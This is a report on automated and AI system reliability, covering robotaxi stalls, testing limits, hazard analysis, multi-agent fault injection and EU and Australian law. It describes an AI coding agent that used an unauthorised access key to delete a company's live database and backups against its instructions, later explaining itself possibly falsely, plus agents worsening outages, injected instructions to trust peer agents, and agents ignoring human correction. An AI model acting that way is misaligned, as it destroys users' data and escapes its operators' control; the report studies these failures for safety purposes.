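The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency crews moved the others by hand. Waymo says not all the stops happened at dark signals, since traffic was bad everywhere. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be a count of stops, because Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

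Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Suppose each worker can answer 120 requests an hour, or 8,400 in total. If every car asks for help once every two hours, the workers receive 1,500 requests an hour and are idle most of the time. But if the 829 cars in a blackout each ask every five minutes, they alone send about 9,900 requests an hour, which is more than the workers can answer, so the queue keeps growing. This problem doesn't show up on ordinary days, because cars in different places rarely ask for help all at once.

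The true request rates aren't public. None of the seven driverless car companies that answered a US senator's questions in 2026 disclosed how often remote workers step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The backlog may not explain every stop. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that mobile networks also failed, which could have cut cars off from the workers.

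Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should help in the next power cut. An earthquake could still cause hundreds of cars to send requests about something the company hasn't anticipated.

People also lose the ability to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the rest, which are usually the hardest. An operator who only watches a machine gets little practice at running it, yet has to take control when something unusual has gone wrong. People also can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

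Some recent evidence suggests that doctors can lose skill after they start using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI before and after they began using AI for other patients. The doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22% of the later ones. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients could explain part of the drop.

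A benefits agency that handles a million claims a month could keep its staff in practice by having them decide a random 1% of claims without seeing the eligibility program's answers. Comparing their decisions with the program's would also reveal faults in the program. At 20 minutes a claim and 140 working hours a month per person, those 10,000 claims would take about 24 people. Deciding all million would take about 2,400, so the agency needs a different plan for when the program fails.

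One option is to keep paying everyone what they received last month. Most existing claimants would get the right amount, but new ones would get nothing. In other systems, holding everything steady can be unsafe, as in the chemical plant with too little cooling water.

### AI agents that repair systems

The software engineer Boris Tane proposes that AI agents respond to outages first, investigating alerts, fixing what they can, and calling a human only when they are stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some companies to try this and the agents to handle many incidents well. But he worries about complex incidents in which an agent doesn't realise it is stuck, so it tries a repair, makes things worse and tries again. When people join later, they have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, and they may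 have to stop the agents from making further changes.

Hochstein's argument is a forecast, and he doesn't describe a case in which this has happened. The forecast is plausible because ordinary automation has already made outages worse. In October 2025, for example, AWS's health checks removed healthy servers until engineers turned off automatic removal.

Even so, agents could be worth the risk. Suppose they shorten 95 incidents a year from 60 minutes to 10, saving about 79 hours. They would do more good than harm if the few incidents they worsened added less than 79 hours in total. But this comparison treats all outages as equally harmful, and an agent that destroys data can do damage that lasts much longer than an outage.

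On 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The agent had run into a problem with login details during a routine task, found an access key elsewhere in the system, and used it to delete what it assumed was a test copy (The Indian Express, *‘No warning, no confirmation’*; Business Today, *It took 9 seconds*, 2026). Nothing limited what the key could do, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

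Rental firms lost bookings, and some had no record of customers arriving to collect cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours. The Indian Express reports that PocketOS restored only part of its data from a backup, while Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that it recovered the data two days later.

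Most of what is known comes from Crane's own posts. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* notes that others thought user error couldn't be ruled out. Business Today reports that the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources, but quotes the agent's statement that nobody had asked it to delete anything. That statement is weak evidence because a language model can write a convincing but false explanation afterwards.

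On either account, a key that worked only on the test copy would have stopped the agent, and a delay before permanent deletion might have. Its instructions didn't stop it, though they prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Backups that the same key couldn't reach would have made recovery much easier. These limits slow down legitimate work, which is probably why small companies skip them. In July 2026, another developer lost data when Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the backups saved only part of the data, and also blames the agent's unlimited access rights.

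### Repairing the harm

Engineers can restore last week's version of a program in minutes, but that doesn't withdraw a debt notice or quash a conviction. Database designers have long faced a milder form of this problem. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long transaction into steps and pairing each step with an action that compensates for it. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. A benefits agency can refund money it has taken and correct a record it has sent to a credit agency, but it can't undo an eviction.

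The agency should therefore delay the steps that are hardest to reverse. If it issues n false debts a month, discovers the fault after T months, and waits D months before collecting each debt, the number of people it has wrongly taken money from is

n × (T − D)

or zero if D is longer than T. With 5,000 false debts a month and a fault that lasts six months, a three-month wait reduces the number from 30,000 to 15,000. The cost is that the agency collects genuine debts three months later. A wait before collection does nothing for people whose claims the agency has wrongly refused, because they go without money from the start. For existing claimants, the equivalent protection is to continue payments until a person has heard their appeal, which means that some people will receive money they aren't entitled to.

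Once the agency has found a systematic fault, it can search for everyone with the feature that triggers it. This requires the original data for each decision and a record of which program version made it. The agency can then run the corrected program on the old cases and pay people what they were owed, without waiting for them to appeal. Random mistakes are harder to repair this way because the people affected have no feature in common.

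Errors that have passed to other systems need tracing too. The message-checking program can use old logs to reconstruct which agents relied on a false claim, even if the system wasn't running the program at the time. Few agencies could trace a false debt through credit agencies, landlords and courts as easily.

Sometimes there is no correct figure to replace the wrong one. Robodebt had stopped collecting the pay records that would have shown what people earned each fortnight, and the government eventually cancelled or refunded the debts as a group. When Parliament overturned the Post Office convictions, ministers accepted that this might clear some people who were guilty. Reviewing each case would have avoided that but taken years longer, and some of the people convicted had already died.

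## How is the risk estimated before people depend on a system, and what does the law require?

Some harm is permanent, so an agency should estimate how often a new program will be wrong before anyone depends on it. The obvious way is to test the program and count its failures. If it fails on a share p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about

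3/n

If a program completes 3,000 trials without failing, that is good evidence that it fails less than once in a thousand cases, because a program with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million cases takes about 3 million trials if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does.

The benefits agency's program takes a tenth of a second per case, so it could work through 3 million old cases in three and a half days. But to test the program, somebody has to establish the right answer to every case. At 20 minutes a case, that would keep about 600 people busy for a year. Checking 3,000 cases would take seven people about a month, so the agency can realistically test modest claims about the program but not very strong ones.

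Checkers also miss errors. In the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, people caught 31% of the errors that they had to apply a rule to detect. If the agency's staff did no better, the bound would rise to about 3/(0.31n), and they would need nearly 10 million clean cases instead of 3 million.

### Failures too rare to observe

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

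Engineers can try to shorten the test with a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the bugs they have already fixed. Butler and Finelli applied one to six experimental programs. For the first, the model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing becomes less productive because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, leaving the rare ones. In tests of one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000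 years of running.

They also calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean record. After a failure-free period t₀, the chance of a further period t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Three months without a failure therefore give even odds of three more, and only a 20% chance of another full year. Evidence from outside the test, such as the developer's record, can justify more confidence, but it is usually weak too. For example, by the same reasoning, a method that has succeeded on all ten projects so far has only an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next.

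Safety standards differ on what to do about this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, by Bishop, suggests avoiding the problem by relying on other protections to prevent a software failure from causing an accident, and on engineers to correct a fault once it appears. An agency could use the same argument to justify a weaker test, provided it detects wrong decisions quickly and can repair the harm.

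### Why a clean record can mislead an agency

The 3/n bound assumes the trials are independent. If the same million people have a case every month, three months without a failure give 3 million trials but cover each person three times. A systematic fault that affects none of them in January will probably affect none of them in February or March. The three months then provide little more evidence than 1 million independent trials, which supports a bound of three failures in a million.

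The bound also applies only to the average failure rate. Even if that rate is below one in a thousand, the agency could wrongly refuse almost 1,000 people every month, and with a systematic fault these would be the same people each time. The agency could draw a separate sample from people with irregular earnings, but it would need another 3,000 cases with no failures to get an equally strong bound for that group.

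Test cases also have to resemble the cases the program will handle. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no way to apply a result from one environment to another. Cases from before a change in the law are poor evidence about decisions after it. Repairs can introduce new faults, so the agency can't simply continue its count of cases after it changes the program. If it releases a new version every month, no version handles more than a million cases.

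AI agents are also harder to test because their earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. A test that starts each agent with an empty history measures how it behaves when it is first put to use. Butler and Finelli point out that if the failure rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes more testing.

### Three ways to look for hazards

Since testing can't settle the question, engineers also analyse the design. A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. At the benefits agency, the event might be that an eligible person is refused and loses the appeal. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, such as an error in intake, eligibility or payment. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, in this case a wrong decision and a failed appeal.

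If each of the three errors affects one case in 1,000, about three cases in 1,000 go wrong. If the appeals stage fails to correct one wrong refusal in ten, independently of the earlier errors, about three cases in 10,000 stay wrong, or 300 people a month. But if appeals use the same faulty record and the same faulty rule, they uphold every wrong refusal, and 3,000 people a month are wrongly refused. The tree can account for this shared cause only if the analyst thinks to include it.

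Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A lost decimal point might score 8 × 3 × 4 = 96, and a double-counted wage 8 × 3 × 9 = 216 because it is harder to notice. The products help set priorities, but they aren't probabilities, and a product of 216 doesn't mean the risk is more than twice as high as with 96.

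STPA, the hazard analysis based on Leveson's STAMP model, looks for unsafe control actions, which can occur without any component failing. The analyst first draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information they receive. For each control action, the analyst then asks whether harm could follow if the action:

- doesn't happen
- happens when it shouldn't
- comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
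- stops too soon or lasts too long.

Suppose the payment component withholds money on every claim flagged by the risk score until staff have reviewed it. To avoid duplicating work, the review queue skips any claim with an open objection. The appeals component, however, waits for the review before it passes an objection to staff. A claimant who objects as soon as the money stops will then wait forever, because neither the review nor the appeal can go ahead until the other is finished.

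An analyst using STPA would find this problem by asking what happens if the hold lasts too long. An ordinary FMEA could easily miss it because payment, review and appeals are all following their specifications. The fault tree above could also miss it because it contains only wrong decisions. A good analyst might still notice the deadlock while using FMEA or a fault tree, but neither method includes a step that prompts the question.

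Comparisons of the methods give mixed results. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both to a collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results. Leveson has described a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, that favoured STPA. Analysts applied several methods to a real nuclear plant design, and they found a scenario that had already happened at the plant only with STPA. They had not been told about it beforehand. This is the right kind of test, but it is a single case described by STPA's inventor.

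### Injecting faults into groups of agents

Engineers can also introduce faults deliberately and watch how the system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) argues for doing this with AI agents because many faults in their communication are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three groups of agents. MetaGPT writes programs in a fixed sequence of steps, Table-Critic answers questions about tables and checks its answers, and Camel uses two agents to shop on a simulated website. Each group ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3. The robustness score is the number of tasks a group solved with the fault divided by the number it solved without it.

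| Injected fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan that can't work | 44–56% | Above 89% | Not tested |
| Confused role for one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% | 61–70% |
| Instruction to trust other agents, plus planted errors | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 | 0% |
| Contradictory or vague request from the user | At most 14% | 17–41% | At most 13% |
| Repeated, circular or misdirected messages | Above 93% | Not tested | Not tested |

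MetaGPT handled faulty message traffic well because ordinary code removed duplicates and kept messages away from agents that didn't need them. That code couldn't recognise a well-formed message with a false or contradictory meaning, so those faults did far more damage. An agency could build similar filters, but they would have the same limit.

The stronger model wasn't always safer. In Table-Critic, the researchers told the checking agent to accept all answers unchecked, then planted errors in the answers. GPT-5 usually followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and caught the errors. A better model therefore can't be relied on to make up for a bad rule in its instructions, though this is hardly a reason to prefer an agent that ignores instructions.

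Jia and colleagues conclude that designs with a repeated checking step withstand faults much better than a one-way sequence. The results fit that conclusion, but each group did a different kind of task, so the effect of the design can't be separated from the effect of the task. Only MetaGPT could receive all 15 faults. The researchers ran each task once per condition, although agents vary from run to run. Camel completed only 33–38% of its tasks when no fault was introduced, so it might have failed some of those on a second attempt even without a fault.

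The low scores for contradictory requests also need careful interpretation, because an agent can't know which version of a request the user wanted if a researcher has added a conflicting condition. Asking the user would be the right response, but some of the groups had no way to ask. This suggests that an agency's agents need a way to refer a case to a person.

Fault injection tools also leave out some of the faults that matter most over long periods. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can disturb messages between agents, calls to models and calls to other software, but its support for memory faults is still in development. At a benefits agency, a false entry in a claimant's record could affect decisions for years. Even a complete set of injected faults would show only what happens after each one, but estimating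 risk also requires knowing how often each one occurs.

### Measuring more than average success

An agent that completes 75% of its tasks might solve the same three-quarters every time, or it might solve each task three times out of four. The chance of solving a randomly chosen task eight times in a row is 75% in the first case and 10% in the second.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues, proposes twelve measures to capture such differences. The measures cover consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and severity of errors. In tests of 14 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Readers found a mistake in how an early version calculated consistency, and the researchers corrected it. The researchers call their definition of reliability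 a working one for measurement.

An agent that wrongly refuses the same claimants every time can still have a high consistency score, so the agency also needs to consider how severe the errors are and who suffers them.

### Testing the whole group in stages

A group of agents can fail even if each one passes its own tests. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes an example on its summary page for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). In an experiment, several agents shared a file system. One agent referred to a contact list that didn't exist, and another created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The others took the file as evidence that somebody had damaged a real list, and all of them began trying to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

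The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, had set out a method for finding such problems in July 2025. Its report, by Reid and colleagues, names six ways in which a group of agents can fail:

- one agent's errors cascade through the others
- agents misunderstand each other's messages
- agents built on the same model share its blind spots
- agents agree with one another too readily
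- an agent misjudges what another knows or intends
- agents' goals conflict.

The report recommends testing a system in simulation, then in an isolated test environment, and then in a monitored pilot, according to InnovationAus' *Multi-agent AI ratcheting up adoption and risk*. The benefits agency might start with invented claimants, then run all five components on copies of real records without paying anyone. In the pilot, the system would decide a small share of real claims while staff read every refusal. Simulation can include rare and dangerous situations, and the pilot shows how real claimants behave.

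*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the institute's follow-up report for the department, recommends also testing the human reviewers by adding known errors to their queue. The agency can also use the results to estimate how many real errors the reviewers miss. Suppose staff catch 62 of 200 planted errors, or 31%, and find 155 real ones in the same batch. The batch probably contained about 155/0.31 = 500 real errors, so staff missed about 345. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

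The follow-up report also describes a problem for managers who have to approve an agent with a broad task. Conventional risk assessment begins with a list of everything a system will do, and nobody can write that list for such an agent. Many organisations respond by restricting the agent until its possible actions fit on a list, which makes the assessment easier but removes much of the flexibility they wanted from it. The report suggests either approving individual plans instead of the whole agent or extending trust gradually, as an employer does with an apprentice. It notes that an agent, unlike an apprentice, can't be held accountable.

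### How well do the estimates predict real failures?

None of the studies of AI agents described here compared its estimates with later failures in use. Jia and colleagues used standard benchmark tasks. Reid and colleagues report a wide gap between what developers can evaluate in advance and what happens in use, and say that data on real failures remain scarce. Public databases mostly record harm that has already become public, and companies have reputational reasons not to disclose the rest. There are also few systems to learn from, because organisations still rarely choose to connect agents.

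The older methods' longer history isn't entirely reassuring. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini said that expensive analyses that had found accidents improbable enough for a system to operate were "so often wrong". Such examples don't give an error rate, because accidents draw attention to the analyses that failed. But even if mistakes in the analysis are rare, they can account for most of the risk.

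Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but one such analysis in a hundred overlooks something that raises the chance to one in a thousand. The overall chance is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 times the stated figure. More precise arithmetic within the analysis would hardly change this. A second team that starts from different assumptions might reduce it, because it could find what the first team overlooked.

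Agencies could improve the evidence cheaply. Before each release, they could publish the error rates they expect for claimants overall and for the groups most at risk. After the release, they could recheck a random sample of real decisions and compare the results with the forecast. After some years, outsiders would know how much to trust an agency's forecasts.

### What European law requires

Among AI systems in use, those that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk face its strictest requirements. These include systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The provider, usually the developer, must manage risks throughout the system's life, test it before release, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. A public body must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it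 first uses such a system.

These duties were due to apply to benefit systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts, has until 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates.

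The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory risk score could qualify as such a breach. Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but only ten for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. Because the deadline depends on when the provider becomes aware, a fault that nobody notices can go unreported for months.

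The Act's definition of AI leaves a large gap because it covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce their output. Its introductory text excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging rule would probably fall outside the definition. At the invented agency, the Act would cover the trained risk score but probably not the eligibility program with the double-counted wage.

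Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not a program counts as AI. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, people can demand human intervention and contest the decision. A benefits agency would more often rely on the third, so the protection depends on the safeguards in that law.

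The word "solely" limits the right further. If a staff member makes the final decision, Article 22 may not apply, even though reviewers often follow wrong automated advice. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to the agency's risk score if staff almost always follow it.

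### What Australia changed after Robodebt

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how the automation works, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed giving a public body the power to monitor and audit such systems. In November 2023 the government accepted the recommendations, fully or in principle.

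Auditors could probably have found Robodebt's averaging just by reading its rules. With a trained model, they would also need access to its decisions and the power to test it on their own cases.

The 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act created a narrower duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Act must disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make, or substantially contribute to, decisions with significant effects on people. This duty doesn't require the programs to be accurate.

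Australian agencies must also follow a government policy on the responsible use of AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* cites version 2.0 of that policy as the source of agencies' requirements. A policy binds officials administratively, and the government can change it without going to Parliament.

### Who is responsible for interactions?

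Most of these duties concern one system at a time, but European law does contain some provisions on interactions.

| Rule | Duty for one system | Duty for interactions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, testing, records, human oversight and incident reports | The system must be as resilient as possible to errors arising from contact with other systems, and monitoring must analyse interaction with other AI systems "where relevant" |
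| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Evaluation, security and incident reports | The provider must assess and reduce large-scale risks that can spread through products built on the model |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions about a person | None in general, but a score from one organisation can count as a decision if another relies on it heavily |
| Australian Privacy Act, 2024 amendments | Disclosure of automated decisions | None |

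The rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, come closest to addressing the danger of a shared component. But they apply to the company that makes the model, which may not know how a housing office or a hospital uses it. If three benefit programmes bought the same faulty income-checking software, none of the rules in the table would clearly require anyone to count the people who lost all three benefits.

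The monitoring duty has a similar weakness. Each provider has to analyse how its system interacts with others, but it may have no right to see inside those systems. For example, a regulator with data from both booksellers could have quickly calculated the gain of their pricing loop, but neither seller could have done so from its own pricing rule alone.

Reid and colleagues' 2026 report sorts systems by this kind of access. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can inspect and stop any of them. When several organisations run agents in a shared environment, they need an agreement on testing, identification, monitoring and disputes. On the open internet nobody has overall authority, and an organisation can either restrict its agents tightly or deal only with agents that meet a common standard.

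The report identifies who could act on each risk and where no existing body can, but it creates no legal duties and makes no policy recommendations. The department compares the shared arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes between two national regulators and two air traffic control systems under common rules. Governments negotiated those rules over decades, and a similar arrangement for agents on the open internet would need infrastructure that isn't yet widely available, such as registers of agents' identities and reputations.
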